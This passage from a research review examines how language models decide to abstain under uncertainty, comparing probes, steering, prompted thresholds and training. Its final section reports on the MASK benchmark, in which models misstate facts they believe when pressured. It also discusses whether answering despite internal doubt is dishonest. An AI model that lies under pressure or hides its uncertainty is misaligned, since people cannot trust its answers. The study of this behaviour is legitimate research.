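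The researchers also tested whether the model used the information that the probe had found. To erase it, they applied a transformation to Flan-UL2's last-layer hidden state that changes the state as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering answerability. They applied it only when the model generated the first token of its reply. F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, and abstention on unanswerable questions, calculated as before, fell from about 33% to 18%. This suggests that the model uses the information, although the edit also did some other damage, since exact matches on answerable questions fell from 87.1% to 82.0%. If the hint works by giving this information more influence, erasing it should also remove most of the hint's benefit, but the researchers ran the erasure only with the plain prompt, so it is not known whether it does.

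The hint lowered the exact-match score on answerable questions by an average of 7% across models and question sets. The largest drop was for OPT-IML on Natural Questions, from 66.1 to 53.9. Results also depended on the hint's wording. In a trial on SQuAD, Flan-T5 gave 85.0% correct replies with the "unanswerable" hint but only 60.5% when the hint was to reply "IDK" if it didn't know. The researchers chose the best of three wordings for each question set, so their results show the effect of a well-chosen hint.

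Equal probe scores also don't prove that the signal stayed the same. Each prompt had its own probe, so the two probes could have relied on different information. With the hint, the last layer at the start of the reply may partly encode the decision to write "unanswerable", and a probe could detect that decision instead of the evidence behind it. The models are old, and results from reading comprehension may not carry over to questions a model answers from memory.

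### Videos that hide the outcome

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) made a similar comparison in *TRAPSBench*, using 16 newer models that take images or video as well as text. They built 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated physics, with one answerable and one unanswerable question in each pair. In some pairs, a wall hides the outcome in one video but not in the other. In others, the video stops before tumbling dice settle, or the question asks about something that isn't in the scene, such as a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

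The standard prompt didn't mention abstention, while the guided prompt told the model to respond "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence was insufficient. The guided prompt increased abstention on unanswerable questions by a median factor of 2.6 across the 14 Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen models. The table shows five of the 16 models on the questions with a hidden outcome. The *d′* values are calculated from the published rates.

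| Model | Abstained, outcome hidden | Abstained, outcome visible | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 11% → 83% | 1% → 3% | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% → 84% | 3% → 7% | 1.0 → 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 11% → 11% | 2% → 3% | 0.8 → 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12% → 58% | 4% → 36% | 0.5 → 0.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 22% → 34% | 16% → 20% | 0.2 → 0.4 |

For the two large commercial models, this is the clearest case so far of an instruction improving discrimination. If the guided prompt had only lowered Gemini's criterion, the model would have abstained on about half of the questions with a visible outcome, but it abstained on 7%. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because a few of the needless abstentions under the standard prompt could come from unclear videos or grading errors, which would make *d′* under that prompt look too low. In the small open models, discrimination hardly changed.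 Gemma abstained far more often whether or not the outcome was visible.

The researchers examined hidden states only in the small open models. They trained probes on one kind of question and tested them on another. In Qwen3-VL 8B the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, depending on the pair of question types, and averages in the other two models ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers picked the best layer using the test questions. When they limited the unanswerable questions to those the model had wrongly answered, the scores stayed about as high in Qwen and mostly well above chance in the other two. So the small models have a usable signal, but the prompt did little to help them use it on questions with a hidden outcome. The prompt helped the large models, but whether it did so through a similar signal is unknown.

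Pramono and colleagues also tested whether the instruction changes the signal in Qwen. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, once with permission to say "I don't know" in the prompt and once without. The two directions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.97. This suggests that the instruction didn't create a new signal, but the comparison doesn't measure whether the signal's strength changed.

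Pramono and colleagues added the direction found without permission to abstain to Qwen's hidden states on answerable questions. This raised abstention from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt and from 11% to 54% under the guided prompt. They conclude that the standard prompt blocks the path from the signal to the reply and the guided prompt opens it. If so, the instruction would literally activate the signal. The prompt mattered less in Gemma, where steering raised abstention from 3% to 17% under the standard prompt and from 25% to 39% under the guided one. It made no difference in LLaVA, where abstention reached 50% under both.

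Pramono and colleagues argue that a higher threshold can't explain the Qwen result, because such strong steering should then have had at least a modest effect under the standard prompt. But the expected effect depends on how far the model initially was from abstaining. On the bell curve that underlies *d′*, going from 11% to 54% is a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. The same shift takes a model from roughly 0.01% to 1%, and in a small sample 0.01% looks like zero. A large difference in threshold would therefore produce much the same overall figures as a blocked path.

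The effect also depended on which scenes the direction came from. Under the guided prompt, directions from the hidden-outcome scenes, including those from questions about details the scenes don't show, raised abstention in Qwen to 75% on average. Directions from the chaotic scenes, such as the tumbling dice, raised it to only 15%, although the direction from the cut-off videos worked well on other cut-off videos. An instruction that gave more weight to one of these signals might have little effect on the other.

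### Confidence and thresholds in four phases

Kumaran and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every question has an answer and the model may simply not know it. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B on the same 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They also asked it separately to rate its confidence in words.
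2. The model could choose a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did.
3. The researchers repeated the second phase with Gemma while steering its hidden states towards high or low confidence.
4. The prompt stated a threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and told the model to abstain if its confidence was lower.

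In their two-stage model, the first stage produces a confidence *C* and the second compares it with a threshold *T*:

*P(abstain) = σ((T − C)/τ)*, where *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)*.

The policy temperature *τ* controls how sharply the model switches from abstaining to answering as its confidence passes the threshold. When *τ* is close to 0, the model always abstains below the threshold and never above it. The prompt in the second phase didn't state a threshold, so the researchers estimated one from the model's choices. For GPT-4o, they report a threshold of 77% and a temperature of 20 percentage points. With these values, the model abstains half the time when its confidence is 77%, and still 27% of the time when its confidence is 97%. The exact threshold is uncertain, because the coefficients in their supplement for a version with confidence alone imply about 56%. The estimated thresholds for the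 other models were 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek.

Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily Wikipedia searches found relevant text. Yet the abstentions were not very selective, with a *d′* of about 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.2 to 0.35 for the other models. This is partly because the confidence scores were a weaker guide than they first appear. GPT-4o's scores had an AUROC of 0.90 when the researchers calibrated them but 0.75 on the test questions, equivalent to a *d′* of about 0.9. For the other models, the equivalent *d′* was 0.5 to 0.75. The models' output probabilities therefore contained better information than their abstentions reflected, but the gap is smaller than the AUROC of 0.90 suggests.

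Their verbal ratings offer another explanation. In all four models, the ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for output probabilities, but they barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60). A model that bases its abstentions partly on such a poor self-assessment is using its own uncertainty, but it will still abstain on many questions it would have answered correctly.

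The third phase was the steering experiment in which Gemma's abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of this effect passed through the confidence stage, as confidence shifted from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% through the policy stage, as the model changed how often it abstained at a given level of confidence.

This split is weaker evidence than it seems. The analysis's measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable, so the measure is bound to explain much of the abstention. The steering vector has the same problem. The researchers built it from questions where the best answer was far ahead of the abstention option and questions where it wasn't, so it may partly represent a readiness to answer. The experiment does show that a modest edit to the hidden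 states can control abstention, but it can't cleanly separate confidence from the decision whether to abstain.

In the fourth phase, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to its own confidence relative to the stated threshold. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a weight of 1. If it were 80% confident, it would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%.

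| Model | Weight on own confidence | Threshold for 50% abstention when 80% confident | Policy temperature (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% | 31 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% | 29 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% | 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% | 17 |

For GPT-4o, a one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold. But the model was also strongly biased towards abstaining, so at 80% confidence it abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. The third column, where DeepSeek looks almost perfect, leaves out the estimated effect of question difficulty and so in effect treats every question as one of the hardest. For a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's figure would be about 96% and Gemma's about 62%.

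All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered also rose, by about one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the threshold. The instruction therefore made GPT-4o somewhat more selective about which questions to answer, as we would expect if the model were applying a stricter cut-off to an informative signal.

### Whether the instruction leaves confidence unchanged

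Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated thresholds change the model's abstention policy and leave its confidence essentially unchanged. Their main evidence is that confidence scores from the first phase still predicted abstention at every threshold. But the first-phase prompt contained no threshold, so later instructions could not affect those scores. If an instruction lowered the model's confidence on every question by the same amount, the first-phase scores would predict abstention just as well.

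Confidence measured *with* the instruction did change. In the fourth phase, the highest probability that GPT-4o gave to any of the four answers almost entirely determined whether it abstained, and the stated threshold added little. The researchers reasonably take this to mean that these probabilities already reflect the decision. The probabilities of the four answers and of abstaining add up to 100%, so a model that leans towards abstaining must give less to the answers. For the same reason, these probabilities can't show that the model's underlying confidence stayed the same.

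Comparing the first two phases avoids this problem, because the researchers left out the abstention option and rescaled the other four. Gemma's favourite option from the first phase was still its favourite on 78% of the questions it went on to answer and 67% of those it abstained on. The correlation between its confidence in the two phases was 0.58 for answered questions and 0.40 for those it abstained on. So offering an abstention option, together with the cautious wording, changed how the model compared the answers themselves. The researchers don't report the same analysis for stated thresholds, but they report that GPT-4o's favourite stayed the same on about 82% of questions in both the second and the fourth phase.

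They also looked for a hidden signal that Gemma might be using or ignoring. In the first phase, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59. Once they accounted for the two confidence measures, the probe's score predicted abstention no better than guessing (0.51). There is therefore no evidence that Gemma's abstentions on these questions depended on information about correctness beyond its confidence, and little evidence that it had such information, though a better probe might find some.

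A probe trained on the same hidden states to predict abstention directly reached 0.77 after the researchers accounted for both confidence measures. Question difficulty and topic explained almost none of this result. Some other property of the hidden states therefore helps predict whether Gemma abstains, but Kumaran and colleagues do not identify it.

All of these probes used the prompt without a threshold. A more direct test would be to train a probe for confidence on that prompt, then apply it unchanged to the same questions under thresholds of 50% and 90%. If the probe's scores held steady, that would support the claim that instructions affect only the policy. Reusing a single probe in this way would also settle whether the signal in Slobodkin and colleagues' models stayed the same or the separately trained probes had found different signals.

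### Why some models follow thresholds and others don't

The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested responded to the stated threshold much more than the small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, which barely responded. According to the fitted equation, when GPT-4o is 80% confident, its chance of abstaining rises from 53% at a threshold of 50% to 80% at a threshold of 90%.

Size is probably part of the explanation, since the four frontier models tested with a similar rule also abstained more at higher thresholds. But it can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3.1 abstained on 66% of questions at both thresholds even though it has more parameters than Gemma (32 billion versus 27 billion).

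The format of the questions probably matters too. In the multiple-choice test, abstaining is one of the numbers the model can output, so it chooses between abstaining and answering at a single token. A model that writes free answers has no fixed set of options to compare. The multiple-choice prompt also listed the steps, which were to estimate the probability of being right and compare it with the threshold, without reporting the estimate. It described abstaining as asking an all-knowing "oracle" for advice, which is more attractive than admitting ignorance. The thresholds also ranged from 0% to 100%, and a model can respond to those extremes without weighing its confidence.

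The choice of models and prompts also favoured a positive result. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase, which removed the model that seemed least likely to respond to a threshold. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. With seven of the 20, Gemma abstained on no more than 80% of questions even at that threshold.

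Gemma's results help most in reconciling the two findings, because the model, questions and format stayed the same and only the wording changed. They show that a model can ignore a threshold under one prompt and follow it under another with the same meaning. The failures of the small open models may therefore depend partly on their prompts, though several wordings failed. Gemma's success with a hand-picked paraphrase also doesn't mean it would follow a threshold in a user's own words. Giving OLMo 3.1 32B the multiple-choice version, with a paraphrase chosen on one set of questions and tested on another, would help show how much of the difference comes from the model.

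## Training, steering and external thresholds compared with instructions

Trying other methods on the same model can show what information an instruction leaves unused. If an external threshold or a steering vector produces more selective abstention than the instruction does, the model had information that the instruction did not get it to use. Gains from training are harder to interpret, because training can also give the model information it lacked.

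The comparison is fair only at matched coverage, when both methods answer the same share of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might be just as accurate if it answered only the 5% it was most sure of.

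### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can apply a threshold to a model's answers instead of telling the model to apply it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon had the 12 small open checkpoints answer every question, converted P(True) for each answer into a probability of being correct, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded *t*. The table compares this with the stated rule plus the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. The gain is the average score per question minus the score for always abstaining. The last column gives the gain from answering only the questions the model would get right.

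| *t* | Coverage, instruction / external | Accuracy on answered, instruction / external | Gain, instruction / external | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | +0.025 / +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | +0.008 / +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / +0.001 | +0.047 |

At *t* = 0.5 the external threshold scored higher for all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75 the difference could be chance, and at 0.9 regrading about three replies per checkpoint would erase it. The clear advantage at 0.5 came mostly from answering more questions, since using P(True) to select the same number of answers was not clearly better than letting the checkpoints choose. So under the instruction the checkpoints mainly answered too few questions, and there is little sign that they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than P(True) did.

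The external threshold also relied on information that prompting doesn't use, because Moon fitted the conversion from P(True) to probability using the correct answers to other questions in the same set. Without conversion, a threshold of 0.75 on raw P(True) scored 0.65, while always abstaining would have scored 0.75.

A conversion fitted on one kind of question can fail on another. With a conversion fitted on TriviaQA, the external threshold answered 29% of the PopQA questions at *t* = 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining and 0.071 below the instruction. With a conversion fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the instruction by 0.104 at *t* = 0.5. For the final version of OLMo 3, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat always abstaining at *t* = 0.75, but 200 were enough. P(True) ranks answers usefully, but its values need to be calibrated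 for the questions at hand.

### A probe that triggers an instruction

A developer can intervene during a reasoning model's long chain of thought, before it answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five such models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing quantity. One problem uses the symbol ⊗ without defining it. The prompt already told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they gave that reply on only 17 to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In the other cases they invented the missing detail or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

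Three kinds of evidence suggest that the models recognise the flaw anyway. First, the models were interrupted at many points in their reasoning and told to answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had never reached a conclusion, it could reply "I don't know" at at least one of these points. Second, when asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, but the question itself reveals that there is a flaw. Third, linear probes separated solvable from unsolvable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, with most above 80% by the end. By then a model may have written that something is missing, so a late probe could be detecting the model's own words.

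The method checks the probe after each stretch of reasoning. When the probe's estimate passes a cut-off, the method inserts a warning that the question may lack information and an instruction to stop if the model is relying on anything undefined. It also cuts the reasoning short.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems | Correct on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
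| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5, so the models didn't just become more cautious. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, each part of the intervention raised abstention on its own, to 50% with the inserted instruction and to 44% with the reasoning cut short. Cutting the reasoning short without the instruction also made the model invent answers more often (on 35% of unsolvable problems, up from 25%).

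A later comparison suggests that a more forceful prompt, given from the start, might have worked as well. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a prompt that warned of missing information and told the model to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as it noticed any. On 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking had an abstention accuracy of 0.794 with this prompt alone and 0.792 with the probe-triggered method. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from the wording and urgency of the inserted instruction. But the comparison used a newer model and a broader mix of questions, so it doesn't show that the probe added nothing in the first study.

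Training did better, with an abstention accuracy of 0.834. The trained model also abstained on fewer answerable questions, 18% compared with 33% for the probe method. If abstention accuracy means the share of unanswerable questions a model declined, these figures give a *d′* of about 1.9 for training and 1.2 for the probe method. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't report how often the model abstained on answerable questions with the prompt alone, so the prompt could have been better or worse than the probe method at telling the two kinds of question apart.

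Their training started from the observation that reasoning models typically mention missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carry on. The reward for a chain of *n* sentences that first mentions the gap at sentence *k* is

*reward = 0.5 + 0.5 · (1 if the outcome is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 · (n − k)/n*.

A model that notices the gap at sentence 10 and abstains at sentence 40 earns a reward of 0.625, compared with 0.75 if it abstains at sentence 20. Across four models, this training raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 17.5 points on average and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 3 points. Rewarding only correct outcomes raised abstention even more on the AbstentionBench questions, so the gain doesn't depend on rewarding brevity.

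### Steering against a prompt

*Dr. No* compares an abstention prompt with steering in LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers found sparse-autoencoder features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable", and others that were more active when it answered correctly. While the model reads the prompt, they strengthen the top three abstention features and suppress the top three answering features. They push harder when the abstention features are already active. These are the results on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that may not fit their images:

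| Method | Correct on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% |
| Withholding answers with low P(True) | 30.4% | 48.5% |

The prompt produced near-blanket refusal. The researchers rank the methods by the harmonic mean of the two columns, which gives steering 38.7 and the prompt 11.5. But that measure gives a low score to any method that goes to an extreme, however well it discriminates. Compared with no intervention, the prompt converted 91% of the model's failures on unanswerable questions into abstentions and removed 84% of its correct answers. Steering converted 26% and removed 16%. If all the lost correct answers became abstentions, both changes correspond to a *d′* of about 0.34. Steering produced a more useful rate of abstention, but it was no better than the prompt at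 choosing which answers to withhold.

A second benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly, so a model that always refuses scores zero. The prompt beat steering when the right option was missing (37.7% against 30.2%) and when the options didn't fit the question (50.5% against 45.5%). Steering beat the prompt when the question didn't fit the image (57.6% against 52.3%). *Dr. No* says in its text that steering beat the prompt on all three, but its own scores contradict this. Combining the two gave 55.5% on questions with ill-fitting options, better than either alone.

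The best evidence that a prompt left information unused comes from a test of Qwen3.5-2B on text-only maths problems. With the prompt, the model got 67.5% of the solvable problems right and abstained on 82.4% of the unsolvable ones. With steering, the figures were 69.2% and 88.2%. Steering was better on both counts, so matching coverage couldn't reverse the result. But withholding answers when the model's output probabilities were too spread out also beat the prompt on both counts, with 68.0% and 86.0%. More than half of steering's advantage in abstention was available from those probabilities alone. The researchers also tuned the steering and the probability cut-off on labelled examples, but tested only one abstention prompt.

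Steering one behaviour can degrade the signal used to control another. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) compare a model's hidden state with a fixed direction that separates passages containing the answer from passages that lack it, and have the model abstain when the score is low. Editing the hidden states to make the model's answers more accurate degraded this abstention score. A correction step removed 63% of the interference in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

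### What abstention training improves

A model that makes fewer errors after abstention training may have learned when to abstain, or may just give better answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two. With *r₀* for the error rate before any abstention and *c* for coverage, the error rate among the remaining answers is

*r = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] · G_dis*.

*G_ans* is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. *G_dis* is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. Suppose a model starts with 40% errors and then abstains on 20% of questions, with a *G_dis* of 84%. Its error rate on the questions it still answers falls to (40 − 16.8)/80 = 29%. If *G_ans* is 5%, the error rate falls further, to 24%.

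The researchers applied this to TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the trained models' abstentions fell on questions the original models got wrong. When the researchers used semantic entropy to withhold the same number of answers from the untrained models, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. The trained models had a lower error rate because they gave better answers, with a *G_ans* of about 5%.

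This suggests a simpler method: train a model only for accuracy and let a probe decide which answers to withhold. At the coverage TruthRL reaches with its default reward, this method had an average error rate of 26.0%, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.5% for the same kind of probe without the accuracy training. The improvement over TruthRL is small and, across all the rewards tested, came entirely from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. The practical advantage is that coverage is easier to control. Moving the probe's cut-off changes coverage immediately, whereas retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards from −0.5 to +0.5 changed it by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases.

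Zhang and colleagues didn't test an abstention instruction, but their result provides a benchmark for one, because the information needed to place 84% of abstentions correctly was available before any abstention training. However, extracting that information with semantic entropy requires several sampled answers, while an instruction has to work within a single reply.

### Training a model to follow the number

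Training can also aim to make a model obey a threshold in its prompt. In an early attempt, described in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers put the rule of Kalai and colleagues in the prompt, drew a random threshold *t* for each training question and set the reward to match. The attempt failed, because the trained model's rates of refusal and error hardly depended on *t*.

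He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure largely to how GRPO, the usual training method, scales rewards. GRPO samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces each reply according to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has six right replies and two wrong ones. At *t* = 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at *t* = 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After the division, each right reply counts +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty can affect training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

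He and colleagues dropped the division. Penalties at thresholds near 1 could then have outweighed everything else, so they multiplied all rewards by (1 − *t*)*ᵇ* and raised *b* from 0 to 1 during training. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns (1 − *t*)*ᵇ*⁻¹(*p* − *t*) on average, which is still positive exactly when *p* is above *t*.

With this change, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters learned to respond to the number. Across eight benchmarks, raising *t* from 0.1 to 0.9 increased its abstention from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on answered questions from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On competition maths, wrong answers fell much faster than right ones as *t* rose. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts where the model can answer about 5% of questions correctly, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average, and it would have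 scored better by always abstaining. The model had learned to apply a threshold, but it greatly overestimated its chance of being correct.

He and colleagues also compared a 30-billion-parameter version of their model with one that was trained to state its confidence and had the threshold applied externally. At the same coverage, the two had similar error rates. Putting the threshold in the prompt therefore made the system easier to use, but not clearly better at choosing when to abstain.

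Moon tried a smaller intervention, fine-tuning OLMo 3 on 2,276 trivia questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of test questions at *t* = 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. After fine-tuning at four thresholds, coverage fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at *t* = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. In both versions, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised coverage at 0.75 to about 93%, so an instruction about length undid most of the effect of fine-tuning.

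### Connecting a signal or creating one

Fine-tuning on thresholds might connect a model's own uncertainty to its replies, or it might only teach the model which questions are generally hard. Moon checked this by training a second copy of OLMo 3 on labels from a different model, which reflect general difficulty but not what OLMo 3 itself knows. The copy trained on OLMo 3's own labels chose no better than the second copy, so Moon concludes that it had learned a "difficulty prior". Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with its own labels than with another model's, though this rests on one training run. The same method may therefore draw on self-knowledge in one model and not in another.

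In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), researchers trained a model to abstain, using no labelled answers. They measured the original model's token-level confidence on each training question, then fine-tuned it to say "I'm not sure" where confidence was low and to keep its own answer where confidence was high. The resulting model performed comparably to one trained the same way with labelled answers. Since the training data didn't indicate which answers were right, the training must have relied on confidence the model already had. The model could still have learned which topics usually make it unsure, instead of checking its confidence on each new question.

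Training can also improve how a model expresses uncertainty when it does answer. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models when the confidence score they attached to each sentence matched how consistently they gave the same answer when sampled again. Their "metacognitive feedback" also has the model predict how faithful its own scores are, and gives extra reinforcement to replies with above-average faithfulness when that prediction is accurate. The table shows average faithfulness over ten datasets, using a revised version of the measure from Yona and colleagues.

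| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The prompt achieved less than a third of the improvement that training did. Both kinds of reinforcement learning used only PopQA questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score to 0.75 on PopQA but left it at 0.20 on a set of questions about hallucination, as expected if the model had learned something specific to the training set. After reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, Qwen scored at least 0.82 on every dataset, including maths. Facts about obscure people seem unlikely to teach a model which maths problems it answers inconsistently, so this training probably taught Qwen to report a general signal it already had.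 But the training changed more than the reports, since Llama's accuracy also rose from 31% to 41%.

Measuring the signal before and after training would be more direct. Zhang and colleagues did this for their accuracy training, which raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Probes refitted to the trained models separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at separating them, so the model's outputs reflected less of its internal signal. After such training, an abstention instruction could therefore have more difficulty activating the signal, even though the model still represents it about as well.

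## Whether a model that ignores its own uncertainty is dishonest

Honesty, in the simplest sense, means asserting only what one believes. Accuracy is separate, because it depends on whether the belief is true, and so is calibration. Suppose a model says it is 90% sure of each answer and gets 60% of them right. Its stated confidence is badly calibrated, but the report was honest if the model's internal estimate was also 90%. If the internal estimate was 60%, the report misrepresented it.

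In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) use a broader standard, by which an honest speaker asserts what it has grounds for, qualifies what is uncertain and withholds what it doesn't know. Stating a guess as fact is then dishonest, even if it is the speaker's best guess. They gave 14 models 3,000 questions chosen to lie beyond the models' knowledge, and overall scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. But a model that declined every question would get a perfect score for restraint, so some of the variation may reflect how readily the models abstain in general.

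### How MASK tests for lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests the narrower kind of honesty. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact. Others ask about it neutrally three times, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and the model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts them. If they conflict, the model has "no belief" and can't have lied. Evasive replies don't count as lies either.

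Among ten leading models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The researchers also told the models, in a system prompt, to respond in an "honest and truthful" way. This raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points for Llama 2 13B. The score is the share of examples without a lie, so some of the gain may come from evasive answers. Training the models towards the hidden states that honesty prompts produce raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

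The MASK honesty benchmark does not measure the gap between a model's uncertainty and its answers, and *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, a post introducing it, says that it isn't a test for hallucinations. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time Kalai asked for his birthday, so by MASK's rules it had no belief to contradict. Gemma 2 9B favoured "BMW" as the maker of the Volvo B58, although a probe ranked "Volvo" higher. Under MASK, Gemma would count as honest if it gave that answer every time. *HACK*, by contrast, calls a hallucination "dishonest" when the answer does not align with the model's internal knowledge. The verdict on Gemma depends on whether its belief is what it says when it isn't under pressure or what researchers can read from its hidden states.

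### The case for calling the gap dishonest

The argument that such a model is dishonest starts from evidence that a model can contain information that its answer is unreliable. The model still gives the answer without qualification. When asked how sure it is, it expresses doubt, so it could have done so in the first place. We would call a person who behaved this way dishonest, at least about their grounds for the answer.

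There is some evidence that models report their own lies when asked. After GPT-4o replied to MASK's pressure prompts, the researchers asked it about its statements in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its self-reports agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. Those cases involved facts the model knew, however. Small models like those Cacioli tested almost never report ordinary uncertainty.

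GPT-5 mini fits the argument better, because it kept answering hard science questions when its stated confidence was too low to justify the risk. But the prompt had asked for its "best answer", and someone who gives a best guess on request isn't vouching for it. An ordinary trivia question also gives a model no obvious incentive to provide false information, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses that incentive to distinguish lying from hallucination.

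### Whether a decodable signal is a belief

The argument also assumes that information in the hidden states amounts to a belief. Philosophers disagree about what would make it one. Representationalists look for an internal representation, while dispositionalists define belief by its connection to behaviour (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

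- accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs
- coherence: it gives consistent verdicts, so that a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true represents the negation as false
- uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects
- use: the model draws on it to produce its output, in the way that beliefs guide action.

They wrote these standards for representations of truth, but the standards apply to uncertainty too. Accuracy alone proves little, since in their earlier work, probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when the test included negated sentences. Uncertainty signals do poorly on uniformity, because Kamiński and colleagues' probes often failed on a different kind of unanswerable question. Several narrow signals fall short of a general belief that one doesn't know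 something.

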